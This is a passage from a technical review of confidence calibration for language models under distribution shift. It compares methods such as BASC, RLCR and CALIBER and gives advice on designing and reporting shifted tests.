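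For developers without labels, fitting BASC again is the least demanding option in the table. It removed the damage from the shift but not the errors that a model makes consistently, which is why more error remained on question answering. Averaging a trained model's stated confidence over several responses is less useful. When Wang and colleagues averaged the RLCR model's confidence over the responses that gave the most common answer, ECE on the general datasets fell only from 0.312 to 0.305, and AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.708. Averaging removes random variation in the scores, but it can't correct scores that are all too high on an unfamiliar subject.

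Repeated responses to the same question can reveal some overconfidence without labels. If the question has only one right answer, the model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. A model that gives 0.8 to one date and 0.7 to another must be overconfident in at least one of them. Damani and colleagues found that these sums stayed close to 1 for RLCR on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on new datasets. The check can't detect overconfidence in a model that repeats the same wrong answer every time.

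### Designing and reporting a shifted test

A fair test of a shift compares two results on the same test questions, one with calibration data from the old source and one with calibration data from the new. Otherwise a harder test set can look like a failure to generalize. Zollo and colleagues' figures allow this comparison. Including a score that uses no calibration data, such as token probability, helps check that nothing else has changed. For models trained to state their confidence, the model before that training can serve as a similar check, as it did for Qwen3-8B's AUROC.

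The test should also mix familiar and unfamiliar questions in several proportions, with one threshold for all of them. The AUROCs for RLCR, CalibSFT and CALIBER on new subjects are averages over separate datasets, so they leave out comparisons between a familiar question and an unfamiliar one, where Kamath and colleagues found most of the damage.

Researchers should apply a threshold from the old data unchanged to the new data, as Shen did from ARC to TruthfulQA, and report the resulting coverage and error rate. AURC can't replace this test because it doesn't use a fixed threshold.

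Tests should include some shifts to easier questions. Most of the tests above go from mathematics to harder factual questions, which favours any method that lowers confidence. Tests on hard questions alone would not have shown that CalibSFT was underconfident on DROP or that the probe was underconfident on code.

For each dataset, a report should give the number of questions, accuracy, average confidence, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, along with the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the accuracy. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so accuracy on it has a standard error of about 3.5 points. *CALIBER* asks each question 12 times, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few questions, so the 30B model's ECE of 0.025 is not precise to three decimal places.

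Finally, someone should read a sample of the confident mistakes. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA answers that were marked wrong despite high confidence from a calibrator trained partly on questions about news articles. In 62 cases, the model had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly different phrase from the reference, so the confidence was justified and the marking rule was wrong. A new dataset usually has a new marking rule, and without this check, the rule's errors can be mistaken for overconfidence.
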